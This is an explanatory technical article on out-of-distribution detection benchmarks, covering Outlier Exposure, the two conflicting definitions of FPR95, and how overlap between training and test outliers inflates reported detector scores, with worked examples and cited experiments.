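# Keeping Training Outliers Separate from Test Outliers in Out-of-Distribution Detection Benchmarks

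## How detectors are trained with example outliers and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its in-distribution (ID) data are examples of those classes, and an outlier is an input that belongs to none of them. Without a detector, a classifier assigns outliers to its classes anyway, with no warning and often with high apparent confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying confidently when it should flag a difficult case for a person.

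Many detectors are trained with example outliers. The best-known method is Outlier Exposure (OE), which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Researchers also test detectors on outliers, but the test means little if these overlap with the training outliers, because a detector is supposed to catch inputs that were unavailable during training.

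### A house number in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. If a neural network trained on it is given a photograph of a house number, none of the ten classes is correct. But the network's last step, the softmax, turns its ten raw outputs (the logits) into positive numbers that sum to one, so some class still gets the highest score.

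An obvious thing to look at is how large the top number is. Hendrycks and Gimpel made this the baseline detector of the field, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ on input $x$. The outlier score is then

$$S(x) = -\max_c f_c(x),$$

with the minus sign there so that a higher score means a more suspicious input. A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold: inputs at or above it count as outliers, inputs below it as ID. If a photograph of a truck gets a top probability of 0.97 and the house number gets 0.60, their scores are −0.97 and −0.60, and a threshold of −0.80 tells them apart.

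The value of the top probability is a poor measure of confidence because the softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. Detection still works because it depends only on the ranking, and outliers tend to get lower top probabilities than ID images do, even when both are high.

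Later methods mostly change the score but still compare it with a threshold. For example, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN, which flattens the softmax and slightly alters each image before taking the top probability as the score.

### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

The right threshold depends on which kind of mistake is worse, so the most common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), doesn't require choosing one. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID example. It is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for random guessing.

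Take an invented test with twenty CIFAR-10 images and twenty house numbers, ranked by some detector from least to most suspicious:

| Position in the ranking | Images |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 CIFAR-10 images |
| 11–13 | 3 house numbers |
| 14–22 | 9 CIFAR-10 images |
| 23–38 | 16 house numbers |
| 39 | 1 CIFAR-10 image |
| 40 | 1 house number |

There are 400 ways to pair a house number with a CIFAR-10 image. The three low-ranked house numbers each rank above 10 images, the next sixteen each rank above 19, and the last ranks above all 20. The detector therefore orders 30 + 304 + 20 = 354 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 88.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out that swapping which group is called "positive" and reversing the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged.

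FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, is defined less consistently. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly, then report its error rate on the other group. Papers differ in which group they use to set the threshold.

- **Recall of outliers.** Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive. In the example the detector must flag 19 of the 20 house numbers, so the threshold has to drop to position 12. Ten CIFAR-10 images lie above that point and raise false alarms. FPR95 is 50%.
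- **Recall of ID data.** Liang and colleagues treat ID images as positive. The detector must accept 19 of the 20 CIFAR-10 images, which puts the threshold between positions 22 and 23. Three house numbers slip through. FPR95 is 15%.

FPR95 has two definitions in this literature: the share of in-distribution (ID) samples wrongly flagged as outliers, and the share of outliers wrongly accepted as ID. For the same detector and images, one figure can be more than three times the other. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) distinguishes the two with the subscripts OOD and ID, and criticizes papers that cite one another but switch definitions without explanation. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found the same inconsistency, as well as papers that never state which definition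 they use. Both definitions were still in use in 2026, the first in *MorphSNN* and the second in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, so comparing FPR95 figures across papers requires checking how each defines it.

A developer needs no outliers to find the threshold that accepts 95% of ID data. The threshold that catches 95% of outliers changes with the test set, but a deployed system must use one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold on ID data or on separate validation outliers. When they tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network, a threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images missed 4.3% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet and 50.9% of the house numbers, even though the AUROC on house numbers was 89.9%.

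AUROC and FPR95 can rank two detectors differently. In one experiment in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a new variant of OE improved FPR95 from the standard method's 69.2% to 63.6% but lowered AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%. The 95% level may also be too lenient. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large image dataset for OOD research, adds FPR99 on the ground that real applications can rarely tolerate rejecting 5% of good data. FPR99 needs a large test set to be statistically meaningful.

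### The Outlier Exposure objective

Ordinary training gives a classifier no reason to output low confidence on strange inputs, since every training image has a correct class. OE supplies the reason. It adds an auxiliary outlier set to the training data and asks for a flat output on it. For a classifier with $k$ classes and the MSP score, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{in}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{out}^{OE}}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x))\right].$$

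The term before the plus sign is the usual classification loss, averaged over ID images $x$ with correct class $y$. It is zero when the network puts all its probability on $y$ and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The expression after the plus sign averages over the auxiliary outliers, which need no class labels. $H(\mathcal{U}; f(x))$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives every class probability $1/k$, and the network's output:

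$$H(\mathcal{U}; f(x)) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \log f_c(x).$$

The loss is smallest when the output is exactly uniform. With ten classes, that minimum is log 10, about 2.30. An output of 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the other nine gives a loss of about 4.15. The derivative with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $f_c(x) - 1/k$, so each training step pushes down the classes above 10% and pushes up those below. The top probability on an auxiliary outlier therefore falls towards 10%, which helps the MSP score because it treats a low top probability as a sign of an outlier.

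The weight $\lambda$ sets how much flat outputs on the example outliers count relative to correct classification. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values they chose so that accuracy would barely suffer. In most of the image experiments, they continued training an already trained network with this objective for ten epochs (passes through the ID data). On CIFAR-10, the classification error rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. The detector still uses the top probability at test time, and its AUROC on house numbers rose from 91.8% to 98.4%.

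The outlier loss depends on the task and on the score, and the uniform target is one version of it. For a model that estimates how probable an image is and has no classes, Hendrycks and colleagues penalised the model whenever an outlier's log-probability was not below that of an ID image by a set margin. The uniform target is still used for classifiers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, applies the same cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. It also tries adding an "outlier" class to the network, and treats the result as a kind of upper bound on performance when the developer knows the outlier distribution during training.

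Developers usually do not know what outliers a detector will meet in use. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this may be difficult to know in advance, so they treat the outlier distribution as unknown and define the OE auxiliary set as disjoint from the test outliers. The network uses the auxiliary set as a stand-in to learn cues that separate ID data from other things, and the claim under test is that those cues carry over to kinds of outliers absent from training. For example, their classifier of house-number digits, trained with natural photographs as auxiliary outliers, detected emojis and letters from street signs. *AP-OOD* (2026) likewise explains that text outliers fully representative of those met in use are hard to find, and a large and varied web corpus called C4 can serve as the stand-in. Testing on the stand-ins themselves would not show whether the detector works on new kinds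 of outliers.

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) states that the canonical formulation permits partial overlap between the auxiliary and test data. The 2018 text contradicts this in its formal definition and in its discussion of earlier work, where it describes the auxiliary data as entirely disjoint from the test data. The disagreement has little practical effect, since Lunardi and colleagues forbid overlap in their own benchmark.

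### The datasets that recur

Most of the experiments on OE use a small stock of public image collections.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images each | ID data; each also supplies test outliers for the other |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 32×32 images scraped from the web | Auxiliary outliers |
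| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 varied classes, 1.2 million training images | ID data; subsets of its classes supply outliers |
| ImageNet-21K, also written 22K | The full ImageNet collection, about 22,000 classes | Auxiliary outliers; raw material for test sets |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels | ID data, validation outliers or test outliers |
| SVHN | House-number digits from street photographs, ten classes | Test outliers; sometimes ID data |
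| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | Test outliers |
| Places365 | Photographs of scenes in 365 categories | Test outliers; sometimes ID data |
| LSUN | Photographs of scenes, in fewer categories than Places365 | Test outliers |

Several of these datasets share a source. Both CIFAR sets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. They have no classes in common, but some are similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. Tiny ImageNet is drawn from ImageNet, as is SSB-hard, a set of test outliers for ImageNet-1K classifiers that takes its 980 categories from ImageNet-21K. Anyone who chooses an auxiliary set and a test set from this table by name alone can easily end up with the same images in both.

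### Three roles and three kinds of overlap

An outlier set can play three roles. Developers train the detector on auxiliary outliers. They use validation outliers to choose settings, such as $\lambda$, or to decide which checkpoint (saved version of the network) to keep. They should use test outliers only to compute the reported score.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public test platform for detectors, includes a CIFAR-10 benchmark with separate auxiliary, validation and test outliers. The auxiliary set contains 597 ImageNet classes, and the validation set contains 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes. The test outliers are split into two groups. The near-OOD group consists of CIFAR-100 and the rest of Tiny ImageNet, which resemble CIFAR-10 in showing distinct objects. The far-OOD group consists of digits, textures and scenes, which plainly differ from CIFAR-10.

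Leakage occurs whenever information about the test outliers reaches the detector before the test. It can happen during validation as well as training, because a developer who keeps whichever checkpoint does best on the test outliers has used them to build the detector. The auxiliary set and the test set can fail to be disjoint at three levels.

**Image overlap** means that the same images appear in both the training outliers and the test outliers. A detector trained on all of 80 Million Tiny Images and tested on CIFAR-100 would be tested on images from its own training data, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their auxiliary set.

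**Class overlap** means that the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers share categories. If each set has a photograph of a different apple, the sets overlap in class even though a search for duplicate images finds nothing. Zhang and colleagues require that the two sets have no categories in common, and they acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD broke this rule.

**Source overlap** means that the training and test outliers came through the same collection and processing pipeline. The 597 auxiliary classes in OpenOOD v1.5 do not appear in Tiny ImageNet, yet both sets consist of ImageNet photographs. Cropping, resizing and compression leave traces unrelated to what a picture shows. These traces can be strong enough that Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet from their benchmark, because obvious artefacts made the outliers trivial to detect. In time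 series, the sensor and the recording protocol leave similar traces. Lunardi and colleagues worry that a model will learn "dataset-specific signatures" of the test sources, so their benchmark draws the auxiliary outliers from far datasets when the test uses near ones, and vice versa.

Two datasets that share images also share classes and a source, but classes, a source, or both can overlap even when no images do. For example, removing the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images still leaves millions of pictures from the same scrape, and it does not filter out any other photographs of the CIFAR-100 classes.

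## Why overlap raises the score

A detector trained on example outliers learns whatever separates those outliers from the ID data. If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, the benchmark measures only how well the detector learned that one separation, an ordinary supervised classification task.

### The density ratio

Write $p_{ID}(x)$ for the probability density of ID data at an input $x$, and $p_A(x)$ for the density of the auxiliary outliers. The most direct way to use both sets is to train a discriminator, a network that outputs the probability that an input is ID. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of its training inputs are ID. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that the discriminator with the lowest expected cross-entropy outputs

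$$P(ID \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{ID}(x)}{\pi\, p_{ID}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_A(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_A(x)}{p_{ID}(x)}.$$

The discriminator's output always falls as the density ratio $r(x)$ rises, so ranking inputs by that output is equivalent to ranking them by $r$, whatever the value of $\pi$. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so they are the same for both scores. A real network is trained on limited data and only approximates this.

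The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about deciding between two distributions, explains why this ratio matters. Among all detectors that wrongly flag at most a given share of ID inputs, the one that flags the inputs with the highest density ratio catches the most outliers. Because this holds for any given share, scoring inputs by the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) notes. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to OOD benchmarks and describes the benchmarked task as binary classification.

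By the lemma, the best possible score depends on the density of the test outliers. If they come from $A$, a detector trained on outliers from $A$ is already estimating that score. If they come from another distribution $B$, the best score is $p_B(x)/p_{ID}(x)$, and training on $A$ may or may not bring a detector close to it.

OE reaches the ratio less directly, because its network has one output per ID class and none for outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what it converges to. An input at $x$ is ID with probability $P(ID \mid x)$, and then the training target is its class. Otherwise the target is uniform over the $k$ classes. The output with the lowest expected loss is the average of these targets:

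$$f_c(x) = P(ID \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, ID) + \frac{1 - P(ID \mid x)}{k}.$$

The OE weight $\lambda$ acts as the assumed number of outliers per ID input. Taking the largest output gives the top probability that the MSP detector uses:

$$\max_c f_c(x) = \frac{1}{k} + P(ID \mid x)\left[\max_c P(c \mid x, ID) - \frac{1}{k}\right].$$

If every input has one clearly best class, the bracket is constant and OE ranks inputs exactly by the density ratio. Otherwise, ambiguity between classes also makes an input look more like an outlier. With ten classes, an input that is 90% likely to be ID, but whose best class has a probability of 0.5 given that it is ID, gets a top probability of 0.46. An input that is 40% likely to be ID and clearly belongs to one class gets the same value. OE therefore approximates the optimal detector for $A$, with a slight distortion from class ambiguity.

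The distortion did little harm in practice. Across five dataset combinations, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 19.5% for OE and 18.9% for a discriminator that shared its network with a classifier.

### A worked example in the plane

Let the ID data follow a standard normal distribution in the plane, centred at (0, 0). The auxiliary outliers $A$ have the same shape but are centred at (3, 0), and a new kind of outlier $B$ is centred at (0, 3). Dividing the two normal densities gives

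$$r(x) = \frac{p_A(x)}{p_{ID}(x)} = e^{3x_1 - 4.5}.$$

With unlimited training data from $A$, the discriminator therefore ranks points by their first coordinate, $x_1$, and ignores the second. Its AUROC on $A$ is the probability that a random outlier has a larger first coordinate than a random ID point. The outlier's coordinate minus the ID point's is normal with mean 3 and variance 2, so the AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.983$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On $B$ the AUROC is exactly 0.5, because outliers from $B$ and ID points have the same distribution of first coordinates.

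For comparison, consider a detector that has never seen an outlier and scores each point by its distance from the origin. An ID point lies farther from the origin than an outlier at distance $d$ with probability $e^{-d^2/2}$. Averaged over the outliers in $A$, this probability is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-9/4} \approx 0.053$, so the AUROC is 0.947. By symmetry, it is the same on $B$.

| Detector | AUROC on $A$ | AUROC on $B$ |
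|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (trained on $A$) | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Distance from the origin | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The leaked test, which uses outliers from $A$, ranks the first-coordinate detector higher, although that detector is the worse of the two on the new outliers, where it does no better than guessing. This can happen even if every test point is a fresh draw from $A$ and no training point reappears in the test.

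The distance detector also depends on an assumption about outliers, though a broader one. It ranks points as more suspicious the lower their ID density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that this ranking has the best possible AUROC when outliers are spread uniformly over the input space. The plane makes this approach look better than it is for photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that learning to tell photographs from uniform noise teaches a detector little about photographs of other classes.

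### Test sets that overlap in part

Usually only some of the test outliers overlap with the auxiliary set. Let $w$ be the share that comes from $A$, and let the rest come from $B$. For a fixed detector, let $G(t)$ be the share of ID inputs that score below $t$, counting ties as half. The AUROC on a set of outliers is the average of $G(S(z))$ over the outliers $z$. Since $G$ depends only on the ID data, the average over a mixture splits into two parts:

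$$\text{AUROC}_{mix} = w\,\text{AUROC}_A + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_B.$$

Overlap therefore adds $w(\text{AUROC}_A - \text{AUROC}_B)$ to the score on the clean outliers. The formula also applies to benchmarks that average AUROC over several outlier datasets, where $w$ is the share of datasets that overlap with the training outliers. Solving the formula for $\text{AUROC}_B$ can correct a reported result for overlap.

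The two AUROCs may also differ because the overlapping outliers are easier to detect. A detector that does not use the auxiliary set provides a check. In the example, the distance detector scores the same on $A$ and $B$, so neither group is easier for it.

The first-coordinate detector scores $50.0 + 48.3w$ percent on the mixture, and the distance detector always scores 94.7%. Their ranking flips at $w \approx 0.93$. Below that point, the test ranks the detectors correctly but still overstates how good the first-coordinate detector is. For example, when half the outliers come from $A$, that detector scores 74.2% even though it is useless on new outliers.

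Less overlap is enough to reverse the ranking when the detectors are closer in AUROC. A detector with an AUROC of 98.3% on $A$ and 93.0% on $B$ would overtake the distance detector at $w \approx 0.33$.

FPR95 is linear in the mixture only when the 95% recall is measured on ID data, because the threshold then doesn't depend on the test outliers. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), which trains on selected auxiliary outliers, and *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) both use this convention. In the plane, the first-coordinate detector accepts 8.8% of the outliers from $A$ and 95% of those from $B$, so it accepts 51.9% of an equal mixture. The distance detector accepts 22.9% of either kind, so the ranking by FPR95 flips at $w \approx 0.84$.

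If the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers, it changes with the mixture of outliers in the test set. The first-coordinate detector wrongly flags 8.8% of ID points when tested on $A$ alone, 95% when tested on $B$ alone, and 90% when tested on an equal mixture. On the equal mixture, the detector is allowed to miss 5% of all outliers, and nearly all of those misses come from $B$. The threshold must therefore be low enough to catch 90% of $B$, which also flags 90% of the ID points.

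### Memorised images and recognisable sources

Overlap can raise a score in two ways. A network can memorise particular auxiliary images and recognise them when they reappear in the test. It can also learn the classes in the auxiliary set, or traces left by how the images were collected and processed, and these help with images it has never seen. Removing duplicates prevents the gain from memorisation but not the gain from learned classes and traces.

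Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, ran an experiment that separates these routes, although it was not about OOD detection. They trained a network to identify which of three large web collections, YFCC, CC or DataComp, a photograph came from. The network was right on 84.7% of held-out photographs, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

They then made three artificial datasets by sampling at random from YFCC alone, so that the network could tell them apart only by memorising images. With 10,000 images per set and no data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the network labelled every training image correctly but did no better than chance on held-out ones. With 100,000 images per set, it could no longer learn even the training labels. On the real datasets, more training images raised accuracy on held-out photographs, because the network had learned patterns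 common to the images from each source.

Networks find these patterns easily, but people struggle to see them. A tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, while twenty researchers who could browse the training images averaged 45.4%. An outlier set that looks varied to its creators may therefore still have a source that a network can recognise.

Researchers disagree about what the networks recognise. Liu and He suspected that content plays a part, because accuracy stayed well above chance after they blurred the images, added noise or altered the colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute most of the accuracy to image resolution. The collections differ in the original sizes of their images, and resizing them all to the same size leaves traces that survive blurring, noise and colour changes. In their experiments, networks could tell datasets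 apart even when the images were computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped real photographs by content, using features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. The groups matched the datasets at close to chance level, but clustering follows the largest differences among photographs and can miss a smaller one between datasets. The experiment with generated patterns is therefore stronger and more direct evidence that traces alone can identify a source.

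Either kind of cue can raise a leaked score. Saleknia and Sabokrou describe an image as a pair $(s, n)$, where $s$ is its content and $n$ is everything incidental, such as compression and resizing traces. In this notation the density ratio splits into two terms:

$$\log r(s,n) = \log\frac{p_A(s)}{p_{ID}(s)} + \log\frac{p_A(n \mid s)}{p_{ID}(n \mid s)}.$$

The best discriminator for $A$ uses both terms. Both improve its benchmark score on test outliers from the same source, but the trace term may be useless or misleading on outliers from elsewhere. Removing the test classes from the auxiliary set does not remove the trace term. Lunardi and colleagues add that scores inflated in this way are not comparable across studies.

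The ranking reversed in an experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues. They trained detectors for CIFAR-10 with photographs from the OpenImages collection as auxiliary outliers, then tested them on held-out OpenImages photographs and on other datasets. The table gives the share of outliers that each detector accepted as ID.

| Detector | Held-out OpenImages | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
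| Ordinary classifier, no outliers in training | 63.7% | 60.4% | 47.9% |
| Separate discriminator | 0.0% | 83.8% | 6.2% |
| OE | 3.5% | 54.1% | 9.6% |

The discriminator was perfect on new photographs from OpenImages, its training source, but worse than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100. It transferred well to house numbers, so the failure was less complete than in the two-dimensional example. OE beat the ordinary classifier on all three datasets, but its OpenImages result would still have been a poor predictor of its CIFAR-100 result. Bitterwolf and colleagues left the OpenImages results out of their averages for this reason.

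### A bound on the gap between auxiliary and real outliers

Wang and colleagues give a formal account of what can go wrong when the real outliers differ from the auxiliary ones. They define the detection risk $R_D$ of a model as its classification loss on ID data, $R_I$, plus $\alpha$ times its OE loss on real outliers. Training can only use the loss on auxiliary outliers, $R_A$. For a model $\hat{w}$ trained on $n$ ID examples and $m$ auxiliary outliers, they prove that with high probability, under certain assumptions,

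$$R_D(\hat{w}) \le \min_w\big[R_I(w) + \alpha R_A(w)\big] + \alpha L\,W(O, A) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

The minimum is the best risk any model of this type could achieve if the real outliers were like the auxiliary ones. The next term is the penalty for the gap between the two kinds of outliers. $W(O, A)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real outliers $O$ and the auxiliary outliers $A$, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $L$ limits how fast the OE loss can change as an input moves. The last two terms shrink as the training sets grow.

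More data cannot reduce this penalty, but overlap between training and test outliers can. If all test outliers come from $A$, the distance is zero, so the penalty disappears and the bound becomes an ordinary supervised learning bound. If a share $w$ comes from $A$ and the rest from $B$, the distance is $(1-w)W(B, A)$, so the penalty shrinks in proportion to the overlap, much as the AUROC formula suggests.

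The bound guarantees a maximum loss, but the actual loss can be much lower. In the plane, $A$ and $B$ are about 4.2 apart in Wasserstein distance, and the first-coordinate detector fails on $B$. Outliers centred at (10, 0) are farther from $A$, at a distance of 7, yet the same detector catches virtually all of them. The loss depends on whether the best rule for $A$ also works on the new outliers.

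*Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) shows that the best rule for the training outliers is also the best for new ones if thresholding the ratio of outlier density to ID density flags the same regions for both groups. In one dimension, this holds when the ID data and both groups of outliers are normally distributed with equal variance and both groups' means lie on the same side of the ID mean. It can fail for groups that look more alike, such as two with the same mean but different variances. The training problem also does not determine whether to flag inputs in any regions that neither ID data nor training outliers reach.

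What a detector learns from one kind of outlier can help it detect a very different kind, so a high score on new outliers is not by itself evidence of leakage. A test that keeps training and test outliers separate shows whether the learning transferred.

Wang and colleagues try to reduce the penalty with DAL, a method that trains against the worst distribution of outliers within a chosen distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary set. The distance in the bound then falls from $W(O, A)$ to $W(O, A) - \rho$, or to zero if $\rho$ is larger than $W(O, A)$. But the training problem becomes harder, so a large $\rho$ can raise the rest of the bound.

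With 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary set, DAL had a lower average FPR95 than OE on five other outlier datasets: 29.7% versus 43.1% for CIFAR-100, and 2.7% versus 4.7% for CIFAR-10. These results fit the theory but do not test it directly. DAL alters the network's internal features instead of the images, and the experiment does not measure the distance to the test outliers.

### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

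Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of a position paper, that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of outliers. OOD detection is meant to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a detector built on a classifier measures whether the classifier is unsure of the class, or whether the input's internal features lie far from those of the training data.

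A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 53.7%.

Some of their strongest evidence comes from deliberately training on test outliers. They trained a linear classifier on the features of ID images and test outliers, then scored it on held-out images from the same datasets. They treat its AUROC as a ceiling for any method that uses those features. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of outliers for ImageNet classifiers, the error was still over 5% even with features from a very large pretrained network.

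They also used the test outliers to select the best feature directions for detecting them. This raised the AUROC of the distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Similarly, the first coordinate in the plane is the best direction for detecting one kind of outlier but doesn't help detect another.

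Li and colleagues say that OE does not solve the problem, for three reasons. The network still has only ID classes to choose from. Features that detect one set of outliers often fail on another. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images also makes it worse at recognising the ID classes in unfamiliar conditions. They applied OE to a CIFAR-10 network, using the 597 ImageNet classes from OpenOOD v1.5 as auxiliary outliers. Accuracy on altered versions of the ID classes fell by over 10%. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

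Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula shows that a network with only ID classes can express the probability that an input is an outlier by spreading its output more evenly across those classes, so the objection about missing classes is too strong. It also means that OE does address which distribution an input came from, but only for ID data versus $A$, and ambiguity between classes distorts the answer. The ceiling that Li and colleagues measured does not apply to OE, because OE changes the network's features during training.

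Their objection about transfer is better supported, and it also applies to networks with an extra "outlier" class. They trained one such network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to detect hamsters and mice. Testing it on new photographs of cups and skyscrapers would not have revealed this failure.

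Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this requires the density of all possible outliers, which nobody knows. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes this approach by estimating a likelihood ratio for each pixel of an image, but it still relies on auxiliary outliers from OE as a stand-in for the unknown ones.

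## How much overlap has raised scores in experiments

The effect of overlap varies widely. Training on a few examples of the test classes can remove most of a detector's remaining errors, but removing shared classes from a large, varied auxiliary set may change almost nothing. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that deliberately added test classes to the training outliers or removed them. The rest is indirect, and other differences between datasets could explain much of it.

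### Training on a few examples of each test class

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) deliberately trained on the test classes because they wanted a method for teams that can collect a few known outliers. Their results also suggest how much training on these examples could raise scores on a benchmark whose rules are meant to exclude them from training.

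They fine-tuned a vision transformer (a type of image network), pretrained on ImageNet-21K, to classify CIFAR-100. At first they used no outliers and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the image's features to the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the features. AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 96.2%.

Then they added one training image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They trained a small linear classifier to sort the transformer's features into the 100 ID classes and the ten outlier classes, and gave an image a higher outlier score when the classifier assigned less total probability to the ID classes. AUROC rose to 98.7%. The training and test outliers came from the same classes and source but were different images.

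They repeated the experiment with the two CIFAR sets swapped, and again with DNA sequences from bacteria.

| Training examples per test class | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as outliers | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as outliers | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 98.5% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 87.9% |

The gains on images look small because the scores were already high. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, leaking ten images in total cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%, and leaking a hundred cut it to 0.5%.

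The bacteria task had more room for improvement. Its ID data are sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and its test outliers come from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Training on a single sequence from each of the 60 outlier classes raised AUROC by about seven points. Presenting such a score as detection of the unknown would be misleading, because a laboratory working in 2011 could not have trained on those bacteria.

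The CIFAR-10 result may also partly reflect the detector learning how each dataset looks, or how its creators sorted borderline cases, rather than getting better at recognizing new classes. Some CIFAR-10 images are hard even for a person to classify. For example, the "automobile" class contains many vans, which CIFAR-100 includes under "bus", and one "cat" is actually a fox. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they reached an AUROC of about 96%, compared with the detector's 99.5%.

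These figures don't isolate the effect of overlap, because Fort and colleagues changed the score when they added the outliers. The gain depends heavily on the baseline. With MSP instead of Mahalanobis distance, the transformer starts at 92.1%, and one image per class adds 6.6 points instead of 2.5. The quality of the features matters too. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave only 88.7%, which is worse than the fine-tuned network's result with no outliers.

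The experiment also has no control that adds the same number of outliers from unrelated classes, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from overlap. Unrelated outliers would probably produce some of it, because they also help.

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) give an idea of how much overlap can raise scores. They applied OE to networks trained on CIFAR-100, using three different auxiliary sets, and tested each network on Tiny ImageNet, which they kept out of training. The generated images in the last row come from a network they trained to produce pictures that resemble CIFAR-100 but show none of its classes.

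| Auxiliary outliers | AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Generated images | 84.4% | 85.6% |

Outliers from another dataset can raise scores by between half a point and almost five points. Fort and colleagues' gain of 2.5 points from ten images falls within that range, although their network started much closer to the maximum score.

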